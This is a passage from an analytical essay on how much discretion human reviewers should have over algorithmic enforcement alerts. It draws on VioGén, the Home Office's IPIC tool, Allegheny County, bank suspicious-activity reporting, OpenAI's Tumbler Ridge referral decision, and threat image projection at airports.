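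An agency should define each class narrowly. In Dakar, for example, officials valued the cheapest properties relatively well and the expensive ones badly. The value of p also depends on the current procedure. If dismissing a flag requires a long written note, officials will probably contest only the clearest mistakes. Their record would then look excellent, but it might get worse if the agency dropped this requirement and they began to contest doubtful cases too.

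### VioGén: officers may raise a rating but not lower it

When a woman in Spain reports a man for gender-based violence, the police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that he will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about the case, and the software rates the risk. The rating determines how the police must protect the woman and how closely they watch the man. It resembles an enforcement alert because it directs scarce police attention, though it is not a finding that the man committed a crime.

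In the version used until 2024, officers could raise the software's rating but not reduce it, according to a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) contains the current rules for the updated system, VioGén-2. It took effect at the end of June 2025 and keeps the one-way design. At the first assessment, officers may raise the rating if they think the woman needs more protection, but only based on signs that the form's risk indicators do not capture. They cannot raise it just because they would weigh the same answers differently.

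Excessive ratings are likely under this design because nobody can directly correct them. A patrol sent unnecessarily to one woman's home is unavailable to another woman, so W includes the protection that other women lose. Officers who think a rating is too high might also be tempted to change the answers that produced it, for example by marking an indicator "not known".

A New York Times investigation found that police rarely challenged the risk ratings from the older version of VioGén, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025). Some women rated at low or no risk suffered further abuse, and dozens died. Officers had the authority to raise these ratings, so permission alone was not enough. The deaths do not show how many ratings a more active officer would have corrected, since that depends on what the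 police knew at the time.

VioGén-2 no longer has a "no risk" level, which the Ministerio de Igualdad still listed in its 2024 statistics. Removing that level raises the minimum rating for everyone without relying on officers to override ratings.

Ratings can still fall, but only after a new assessment. If there are no further incidents, officers must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within 7 days and a medium-risk case within 30 days. When the software marks a medium- or high-risk case as potentially lethal, they must wait at least a week before the first reassessment, so that protection does not drop sharply at a critical time.

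Closing a case involves more judgement. In general, the rating must be low and no court measures may be in force. The officer must also have contacted the woman and concluded that the conditions for another attack do not exist. If the case had a medium or higher rating in the previous three months, it must be supervised for at least three months before it can be closed.

Judges and prosecutors receive the result of a follow-up assessment only if the risk has gone up, so they don't routinely see reductions, even though a mistaken reduction could be fatal.

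### The Home Office: reasons only for disagreement

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). In evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office, the Home Office described "business rules" that include or exclude certain conditions and so recommend the next action for staff to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials through freedom of information requests. The materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK.

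According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one.

The effect of asking for reasons on one side only can be added to the cost formula. Let k be the effort of writing an explanation, measured on the same scale as the reviewer's concern about mistakes. Rejecting a recommendation now costs her q × M + k, while accepting it still costs (1 − q) × W. She will reject it only when

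q < (W − k) / (W + M)

Suppose she regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so W and M are both 1, and the burden of explaining a rejection, k, is 0.4. Her cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so she will now accept recommendations she thinks are 30% to 50% likely to be right, even though she believes rejecting them would be better. If k is as large as W, she will accept everything. But if both choices require an equally long explanation, k cancels out.

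The evidence for this effect is indirect. In the labelling experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took more work. Privacy International infers from IPIC's design that officials are likely to rubber-stamp its recommendations, but does not report how often they reject them. In August 2025, the group complained to the data protection regulator about IPIC and a second tool, according to its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

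The Home Office maintains that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a Guardian report on a wider set of tools. This does not answer the criticism, because an official who accepts every recommendation still formally makes the decision.

Overrides depend on more than the effort they take. American immigration officers had to explain every objection, yet they objected to low ratings far more often than to high ones. Having to give reasons may deter people with mild doubts but not those with a strong preference.

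One argument for requiring explanations only from officials who reject a recommendation is that an accepted recommendation already has a recorded basis, the rule that produced it, while a rejection would otherwise have none. But the rule shows only why the software selected the case, not whether the official checked it.

Reviewers could give reasons for both choices in less time by writing one line in every case and a full note in a random tenth, selected after they have decided. Under this rule, neither choice would require more writing than the other. In the tax example, ten-minute notes on a tenth of all 5,750 decisions would take the ten reviewers 1.6 days, compared with more than 11 days for notes on every dismissal.

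### Allegheny: investigation as the default

In Allegheny County, child protection reports with a high removal score were investigated by default, and only a supervisor could waive the investigation. This design encourages unnecessary investigations, because it takes two people to drop a report but only one to pursue it. Yet workers and supervisors dropped about a third of the reports that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. There was no comparison group without the default, so how many more they would otherwise have dropped is unknown.

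Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied how workers' use of discretion varied with experience, using reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They defined senior workers as those who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and at least 300 afterwards. Senior workers were far more likely than newer colleagues to send a report for investigation, given the same score and similar facts. The newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely, so the tool's influence may grow as experienced staff leave, even if nobody changes the rules.

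Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated for the county's faulty scores, which weakens the case for reserving overrides for experienced staff. The finding also partly eases the earlier worry that people who had never worked without the tool would be worse at resisting its errors.

A large county in the western United States gave its staff more freedom. Teams of up to three caseworkers, led by a supervisor or administrator, decided which reports to investigate and could use a risk score as they saw fit. Because of a technical limitation, the score was available in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this difference to estimate the score's effect, with about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023.

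Teams with access to the score sent fewer low-risk reports for investigation and assigned more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive procedure. Their decisions on higher-risk reports did not change, and the effects faded over time. Making a score optional encourages staff to ignore it, and these results are consistent with that. They do not show that the teams should have followed the score more, because it used no information from the new report and did not match the legal test for an investigation.

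The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What the reviewer may do | Reasons and signatures | Error it invites | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén-2, Spain | Raise a rating, but not lower it | Signs that the form misses; recorded grounds for closing a case | Ratings that stay too high | Police rarely challenged ratings in the older version, according to journalists |
| IPIC, UK | Accept or reject a recommendation | An explanation for rejection only | Too much agreement | Indirect, from an experiment on other work |
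| Allegheny County, 2016–19 | Investigate, or propose to drop a report | A supervisor's approval to drop a report with a high removal score | Unnecessary investigations | Staff still dropped about a third of marked reports |
| Western US county, 2020–23 | Use the score or ignore it | Decision by a supervisor-led team | Neglect of useful scores | Small effects on low-risk reports, which faded |

### What supervisors should control

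A supervisor can repeat the reviewer's work by reading the same file and signing the same form, but whether this is worthwhile depends on which decisions she checks. In the tax example, reviewers escalated 1,710 cases, 990 of them against honest filers, and dismissed 4,040, including 80 violators. If she read the escalated cases, 58 of every 100 decisions would be wrong, compared with 2 of every 100 if she read the dismissals.

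At five minutes a file, one supervisor would need about 24 working days to read the escalated cases and 56 to read the dismissed ones. If she is equally good at spotting both kinds of mistake, reading a dismissed file would be as useful as reading an escalated one only if a missed violation were about 29 times as bad as a wrongful audit. A tax authority should therefore normally require the second signature before an audit. Child protection agencies have more reason to require it before a dismissal, as Allegheny did, because a missed case can end in a child's death.

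A second check is more useful if it adds evidence. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement* reports that Home Office policy on live facial recognition requires immigration enforcement staff to verify every alert, including through a secondary identity check, before they approach anyone. An identity document can prove that a match is wrong, while a supervisor who looks at the same two photographs may repeat the reviewer's mistake. The policy does not show how thoroughly staff carry out these checks.

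Supervisors can review a random sample of the decisions they do not sign, with the authority to reopen them. This would mainly let them find out whether reviewers are misunderstanding a type of case, and correct those reviewers. It will recover few missed violations, since a sample of 100 dismissals in the tax example would contain about two.

Supervisors also need the power, which reviewers usually lack, to stop a faulty rule from producing more alerts. The fault in Allegheny County's tool lasted until February 2019, and call workers compensated for many of the wrong scores one report at a time without knowing about it. Good overrides can therefore hide a defect unless somebody looks for a pattern in them.

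In the British border system, staff could see errors in watchlist records but could not correct them at the source. A dedicated team had corrected wrong records in real time until the Home Office introduced a new watchlist system, Helios, in October 2024. After that, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and staff had no proper way to report errors to the owner, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. Some travellers faced extra checks because of wrong information. After the Home Office set up a temporary reporting route, staff raised more than 6,500 incidents, and by March 2026 about 5,000 incorrect records were gone.

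A sensible limit would be to let a supervisor suspend a rule for a few weeks while the people responsible for it investigate. She should have to show that the alerts were wrong, not just unpopular. The American immigration agency changed its scoring to reduce overrides, apparently without checking whether its officers' objections were right. A supervisor with unlimited power to suspend rules could make the same mistake on a smaller scale, by suspending a rule to reduce overrides without checking whether the objections to it were right.

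The power to act without an alert needs a different limit. In the tax example, the software missed 200 violators among 94,250 unflagged returns, so the odds that an unflagged filer is a violator are about 1 to 470. To reach a cut-off of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, an official would need evidence about 157 times as likely to arise for a violator as for an honest filer. For a flagged return, evidence about twice as likely would be enough. A vague suspicion can therefore justify auditing a flagged firm, but auditing an unflagged one requires stronger evidence, such as an employee's copy of a second set of accounts. Officials should record this evidence before they act, because the power to act without an alert also lets them harass a firm they dislike.

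### The case for narrow discretion

Consistency is the most general argument for limiting discretion. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, treats consistency as a basic part of the rule of law, meaning that similar cases get similar decisions whoever handles them. In many large decision-making systems, the outcome depends heavily on which official handles the case. A supervisor who can change any result may add her own habits to the variation among her reviewers.

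Bias and corruption are also reasons to limit discretion. The immigration officers used their discretion mostly against people with low risk ratings. An inspector who can drop a case because a firm "looked fine" can also take a bribe to drop it.

But software can be consistently wrong. The software at Michigan's unemployment agency repeatedly averaged claimants' wages by the same faulty method, and more freedom to reject its findings would have helped the people accused. Senegal's audits showed that restricting discretion at one stage does not remove bias or bribery at the next. Agencies can also reduce inconsistency without making the software binding. Haim and Vaithianathan cite earlier research in which training, monitoring and review by colleagues tended to work better than correcting decisions afterwards.

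### The case for wide discretion

Discretion lets officials use relevant information that a form has no room for and that the designers of a tax model did not anticipate. For example, a caterer may have high costs because of a van, a flood or a supplier's bankruptcy. However, most of the bail judges studied had extra facts about defendants and still predicted misconduct less well than the algorithm. An agency could follow the Spanish approach and allow an override only if the official can name a relevant fact that the software did not consider. Tax agencies could apply this rule to overrides in both directions.

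The law may also require some discretion. English courts do not allow an official with statutory discretion to apply a policy so rigidly that she refuses to consider exceptions. In the EU, an agency that banned overrides could bring its scores under the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. One-way discretion has a milder form of this problem, because a reviewer who can only raise a rating cannot help a person who wants a lower one.

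Haim asks whether a US agency may use an algorithm to bind its own officials. The agency can adopt and change the algorithm with little formality if it counts as guidance, but must first publish it and invite public comment if it counts as a legislative rule. Haim considers it unclear which factors would decide which category applies. An agency that makes its scores binding therefore takes a legal risk that it would avoid by making them advisory.

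Testing who is right in disagreements accounts for most of these arguments. Prejudice, carelessness and bribes increase the share of dismissed flags that are real violations, and useful private information reduces it. But the test does not measure consistency. Two offices could make equally few errors while treating identical firms differently, and an agency may reasonably accept slightly more errors to avoid that.

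### From opening a file to imposing a penalty

An agency should use different cut-offs at different stages of a case. A letter asking the caterer for a receipt is a small burden on her, while ignoring the flag could mean missing a violation. An audit takes days of her time. A mistaken penalty takes her money and may damage her reputation, whereas an agency that wrongly waives a penalty may still be able to collect the tax. The invented ratios below show how the cut-off changes.

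| Decision | W | M | Pursue if q is at least | Average flag (13.9%) | Flag that survives review (42.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a receipt | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Open an audit | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| Impose a penalty | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | No | No |

The audit would have to produce evidence at least four times as likely to turn up for a violator as for an honest filer to justify the penalty. Even that may not be enough, because the law sets its own standard of proof, which an agency cannot lower by giving heavy weight to missed violations.

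The best direction for discretion also changes as a case proceeds. Early on, officials should be able to escalate or drop a case, because the steps take little effort and a tip may reveal something the software missed. At the penalty stage, a supervisor should be free to reduce or drop the penalty, but not to impose or increase one because of a risk score. The score was a reason to examine the caterer's accounts. Once an auditor has determined whether her high costs are explained, counting the score again would use the same fact against her twice.

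## What makes reviewers escalate too much or too little?

The cut-offs in the last section are based on the harm that each mistake does to everyone. A reviewer also has to think about how each mistake would affect her. If she dismisses an alert and the firm turns out to have cheated for years, her name is on the file. If she escalates a case that comes to nothing, an auditor loses a few days and the taxpayer pays an accountant, but people seldom ask who escalated it.

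### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose again that a missed violation is three times as bad as a wrongful pursuit, which makes the agency's cut-off 25%. On the same scale, a miss harms the reviewer by 3, through blame, but a needless audit harms her by only 0.1, through complaints from the audit team. Her personal cut-off is 0.1 / (0.1 + 3), or about 3%. She will escalate an average flag from the tax example, which is 13.9% likely to be right, even though dropping it would do less harm.

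A recommendation on file makes the problem worse. If the software flagged the firm, anyone who looks back at the case will ask why the reviewer ignored it. If the software gave the firm a low score, she can answer that the software missed it too. Suppose this excuse cuts the blame from 3 to 0.3. Her cut-off for an unflagged firm is then 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. If she thinks a flagged firm and an unflagged firm are each 10% likely to be cheating, she escalates only the flagged one.

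A reviewer may follow the software without trusting it at all, because she has to defend her decision only when she disagrees with it. To an outsider, this looks like automation bias. Teaching her that most flags are wrong would not change her decision, because she already knows that.

The evidence for this motive in public agencies is indirect. The Polish employment advisers' reluctance to correct their algorithm fits it well. The weaker bail judges made harsher decisions after someone on release committed a violent crime, which could reflect fear of being the next judge in the news or simply alarm at the crime.

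Reviewers can also be under pressure to escalate too little. A reviewer whose manager counts closed cases loses time on every escalation, and a company that escalates a customer's case may lose that customer. Banks face both pressures.

### From alert to report in a bank

American banks report every cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals know the limit and split their deposits to stay below it, so since 1996 banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports, which depend on judgement. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) explains that the authorities left "suspicious" vague on purpose. The vagueness stops launderers from learning the rule, but it also leaves banks unsure whether they have followed it.

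A bank's monitoring software raises an alert when, for example, a payment crosses a preset limit or matches a name on a sanctions list. In a typical bank, an analyst closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who studies the customer's wider history and recommends whether to report. Reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that forwards them to law enforcement.

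FinCEN (2025) restated one of the legal tests in guidance issued jointly with the banking regulators. A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules. It generally has 30 days to report after it detects the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under this test, an analyst who suspected nothing can still be at fault if someone later decides she had reason to suspect.

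### Where the 95% figure comes from

People in the industry often say that 95% of these alerts are false. In *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics*, Mehta, Musgrove and colleagues (2026) cite industry estimates of more than 95%. Their experiment could not check the figure because it used 1,000 synthetic accounts, 20% of which they had designed to be suspicious. They point out that privacy and bank secrecy rules stop banks from sharing customer records. Those rules also make it hard for outsiders to test such claims. FinCEN's counts of reports cannot show what share of alerts are false, because FinCEN does not receive the alerts that banks close.

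The figure implies a precision of about 5%, not a false-positive rate of 95%. It is also unclear what "false" means here. If an analyst closes 950 of 1,000 alerts and the bank reports the other 50, the bank may count 950 false alerts. By that count, a bank that reported every alert would have no false ones. But the analyst may have closed some real cases, and some of the 50 reported customers may be innocent. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

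### How fines can make reports useless

Takáts (2011), published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, models how fines affect this process. He analyses a single transfer, but his formulas also apply to a batch of alerts. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 alerts involve money laundering. After reading each file, the analyst is either suspicious or not, and she is right 80% of the time. She is therefore suspicious of 230 alerts, of which 40 (17%) involve laundering, and unsuspicious of 770, of which 10 (1.3%) do.

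The authority can see whether the bank reported a case, but not how suspicious the bank's reviewer was. It investigates harder where laundering is more likely. Suppose the bank reports only the 230 suspicious cases, and the authority investigates 67% of them and 5% of the rest. It would then carry out about 193 investigations and uncover about 27 launderers.

The bank pays a fine only if the authority uncovers laundering that the bank did not report. Nobody fines it for reporting an innocent customer. It will therefore report even an unsuspicious case when

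chance of laundering × chance that the authority finds out × fine > cost of a report

If a report costs $100 in staff time, the bank starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds about $154,000 (1.3% × 5% × $154,000 ≈ $100). The authority can then no longer use the reports to tell suspicious customers from the rest, a problem Takáts calls "crying wolf". It has to spread its 193 investigations evenly over 1,000 cases, and finds about 10 launderers instead of 27.

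| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Ignores the alerts | 0 | About 10 |
| $100,000 | Reports cases it finds suspicious | 230 | About 27 |
| $200,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | About 10 |

The $4,000 fine fails because examining alerts also costs money. At $10 an alert, the bank would spend $10,000 on examination and $23,000 on reports, and would still expect $7,700 in fines for cases its analyst misjudged. That totals $40,700, slightly more than the $38,500 in fines it would expect if it ignored all 1,000 alerts.

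The model has two surprising results. First, fines should go down if money laundering becomes more harmful, because the authority will investigate more and uncover more of the cases the bank left out, so the same fine will put more pressure on the bank to report. Second, reports can be too cheap. If a report cost $3 instead of $100, no fine in this example would get the bank to examine its alerts without also making it report all of them. Takáts expected technology to reduce reporting costs, and software that drafts reports would do so.

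The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats a report as a yes or no, but real reports describe the transaction, so investigators can sort them and some information survives. It assumes that nobody can check afterwards how suspicious a case looked at the time. It also treats the bank as a single decision-maker. An analyst who fears for her job may want to report more than the bank's fines alone would justify, and then even a moderate fine could produce too many reports.

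### What happened when pressure rose

Takáts thought American data fitted his model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that deposit-taking institutions filed grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were coming to see reporting as the way to avoid trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

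FinCEN's complaint is better evidence than the trends. Prosecutions also depend on what prosecutors choose to pursue, so a few years of national totals cannot show that extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions. The fall began before FinCEN imposed its first fine, although other penalties had been rising since 1996.

Italian data provide a better test, because they cover individual banks before and after inspections. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened. The additional reports were not all low-quality, so the banks were doing more than protecting themselves.

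This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive, and suggests that the pressure from Italian inspections had not reached that point. It is evidence against the simpler claim that any extra pressure on reviewers produces useless escalations.

Accuracy may not be the only aim, either. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) modelled the newer rules, which let banks concentrate on the riskiest customers, and found that fewer mistaken and missed reports can come with weaker deterrence.

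### Does a bank have to explain why it did not report?

Until recently, many American banks wrote long notes on the cases they decided not to report. In September 2025, Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley acknowledged the industry's complaint of "an increasingly onerous level of documentation", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. Under guidance dated 9 October 2025, banks do not have to document a decision not to report, and if they choose to, a short statement is usually enough.

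The guidance did not change the law, because FinCEN had only ever encouraged such notes, in 2006. The guidance also addresses a similar misunderstanding. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and people came to treat this as a duty to review the customer again after every report. FinCEN had to explain that no such duty exists. When the penalty is for doing too little, cautious staff can start treating a suggestion as a rule without being told to.

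Requiring long notes only for dismissed alerts encourages reporting, just as the Home Office's one-sided explanations encourage acceptance. Takáts's model can be used to estimate the size of the effect. If a report costs $100 and a note on a dismissed alert costs $80, reporting costs only $20 extra. In the example, the bank would then report everything if the fine were above about $31,000, so the earlier $100,000 fine would no longer work. With a one-line note that costs $5, the bank would report everything only if the fine were above about $146,000.

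The guidance therefore removes a reason to over-report, but analysts still fear being blamed. If a case an analyst closed later proves to be laundering, a note is her only evidence that she considered it. Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, a legal commentary, still called it prudent to document these decisions and recommended doing so. Banks that follow this advice will keep writing notes, though they can now defend shorter ones.

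### When nobody reports

Banks can also report too little, as the $4,000 fine in the example shows. In the mid-2000s American regulators fined Riggs Bank $25 million, Arab Bank $24 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million for failing to file reports. Takáts writes that regulators officially punish a bank for lacking proper procedures, but in practice they judge the procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight.

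In a recent case outside banking, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, examined an alert at length but did not pass it on. OpenAI is not a public enforcer, but its staff face the same choice as a bank's investigators because they decide which users to report to the police.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account for content linked to violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

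The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's threshold for telling the police at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. It has since loosened how it applies this test. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a case may now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She added that if OpenAI found the suspect's account today, it would refer it to the police.

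The evidence has changed more than the wording. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, still sets the threshold at an "imminent and credible risk" of "harm to others", but omits the word "serious". O'Leary dated the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, but OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked for the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

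Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. The user also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting. O'Leary's statement that the new criteria would catch this account was made with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many harmless users the same criteria would refer to the police.

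Before the shooting, OpenAI had strong incentives not to refer users to the police. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people were furious when the company disclosed in 2025 that it might pass users' conversations to the police. OpenAI also said it had to weigh users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. A missed case harmed strangers, and the company could expect to bear little of that harm.

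*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that some lawsuits allege OpenAI's global affairs team blocked staff recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. British Columbia also sued in September, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). If the allegations are true, the reviewers' judgement was not the problem, and better training for them would not have helped.

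OpenAI now has strong reasons to refer more people. It says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by outcome. OpenAI has promised a first report in early 2027. Until it publishes outcomes, readers can't tell whether the referrals reflect better detection of dangerous users or the kind of defensive reporting that FinCEN complained about in 2005.

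### Making it safer to be right

Takáts proposed changing the bank's incentives directly. Regulators could lower fines, or promise banks that report well a period without fines. They could also charge a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would raise the highest workable fine from $154,000 to $231,000, so the $200,000 fine would no longer make the bank report everything. Regulators could return the fees to the industry as a whole, since the fee only has to make each extra report cost the bank money.

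Takáts offered these as untested suggestions for debate. A promise to banks that "report well" would backfire if regulators judged quality by the number of reports. The nearest equivalent inside a public agency would be to charge a team's budget for the needless audits it requested, but the team might then drop difficult cases as well as weak ones.

Sharing responsibility is a more common remedy. A reviewer who decides with a colleague carries less of the blame, so she may feel freer to dismiss a weak case. But about a dozen people looked at the Tumbler Ridge account, and their number did not determine the outcome because the company's leaders made the decision. When many people share a decision, each may also assume that someone else will object. An agency can limit both problems by naming one person to decide and recording what the others recommended. This record would also help settle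 disputes like the one over OpenAI's global affairs team.

Protecting reasoned dismissals addresses the fear of blame more directly. The agency would promise to judge a dismissal by what the reviewer knew at the time, even if the case later turned out badly. To keep that promise, it needs some evidence of what she knew. In Takáts's model no such evidence exists, so regulators can judge only by results. A line written on the day, such as "van purchase explains costs, receipt seen", would provide that evidence. The American guidance is right that long notes are wasteful, but a bank that stops writing notes altogether also removes its analysts' best protection. This remedy seems the most promising of the three for public agencies because it takes little time and keeps the penalties for real carelessness, though none of the studies described here has tested it.

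Telling reviewers how their cases turned out could make them more accurate. In Takáts's model, a more accurate analyst also widens the range of fines that work. The bank has less reason to report the cases she finds unsuspicious, because fewer of them involve laundering, and more reason to have her review the alerts.

However, the feedback has to cover ordinary outcomes. Reviewers hear about a missed case that ends in disaster whether or not the agency tells them. They seldom hear that an audit they requested found nothing, or that a firm they did not escalate was honest. If they hear only about the disasters, they will learn to escalate more, regardless of the evidence.

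## How can an agency test whether its review works?

Reviewers seldom learn how their ordinary cases turned out, and their agency often doesn't know either. Lawmakers have still mostly assumed that human review works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that existing policies did not require agencies to test, before launching an algorithm, how well staff and the algorithm work together.

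### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that people usually cannot do what these policies ask of them. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to notice its errors, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves. In London, for example, police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

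Green also argues that ineffective oversight itself does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than those who used it.

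He also rejects the idea that frequent overrides are a healthy sign. If a tool needs that many corrections, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That argument fits enforcement alerts poorly. In the tax example, 86% of flags were wrong, yet a flagged return was about 14 times as likely as the average return to contain a violation. A list of leads can be useful even if most of them are wrong, as long as someone checks each lead before it harms anyone, which nobody did properly in Detroit.

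Green would replace blanket oversight rules with a two-stage process. In the first stage, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that the proposed oversight works. It would test the tool with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring those officials after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this process on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

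### How well the argument holds up

Evidence on bail judges and Boston's restaurant inspectors mostly supports Green's pessimism, since their overrides tended to make results worse or no better. Child protection staff are the main exception. Green notes that Allegheny County's call workers overrode many errors. In the later trial by Grimon and Mills, children came to less harm when workers could see a risk score.

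That trial supports Green's demand for evidence, although it contradicts a general claim that people cannot work well with algorithms. Nobody could have predicted the result from the job description, and the county knows it only because researchers randomly varied access to the tool.

Green's burden of proof is harder to defend. In doubtful cases he would leave decisions to officials until research shows that the algorithm helps, but he doesn't ask for similar proof that officials do well alone. In Boston this default would have left the choice of targets to inspectors, who chose worse ones than the algorithms did.

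His process also has practical problems:

- Laboratory volunteers may behave differently from officials, and a laboratory cannot easily reproduce a backlog or the fear of being blamed for a missed case.
- Software changes often. A full public review of all 19 versions of the American immigration agency's risk tool would have been slow.
- Green wants the source code and training data to be open to scrutiny, but a tax evader could use them to work out which returns avoid a flag.
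- Approval is only as good as the scrutiny behind it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that a 30-day comment period may be too short for a system that took years to develop.

An agency could address the secrecy problem by showing the code to an independent body in confidence and publishing only the error rates. The other problems are reasons to rely more on testing after launch.

### What the agency normally cannot see

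Testing after launch is difficult because an agency learns the truth mainly about the cases it escalates. The earlier example of 100,000 tax returns shows how much this leaves out.

| What happened to the return | Returns | Violators among them | Does the agency find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and escalated | 1,710 | 720 | Yes, if the audit is good enough |
| Flagged and dismissed | 4,040 | 80 | Rarely |
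| Never flagged | 94,250 | 200 | Rarely |

The agency sees that 42% of its audits find a violation, but this rate doesn't show how many violators its reviewers dismissed. If stricter reviewers escalated only 855 returns, 360 of them with violations, the rate would still be 42%, but the reviewers would have dismissed 440 violators instead of 80.

### Planting alerts with known answers

An agency can avoid the problem by adding cases to the queue that it already knows the answers to. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted.

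Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The airport planted an item in 2.9% of bag images. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average.

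Reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. If a test becomes k times as long, then

new reliability = (k × old reliability) / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

By this formula, it would take about 170 images to reach 0.8 and almost 390 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues cite advice that a test should reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person tested. An agency that disciplined someone over a few planted cases would be acting on a result that largely reflects chance.

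The researchers also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to catch the real items. This is encouraging, because screeners at one airport had thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Earlier research, however, found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

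The airport study tested whether screeners found planted threats, such as knives. Enforcement reviewers more often have to reject mistaken alerts, which the study did not test. The system recorded hits and misses but not how often screeners stopped harmless bags. A tax authority would need to plant both correct and mistaken alerts, because a reviewer who dismissed every alert would pass a test that contained only mistaken ones.

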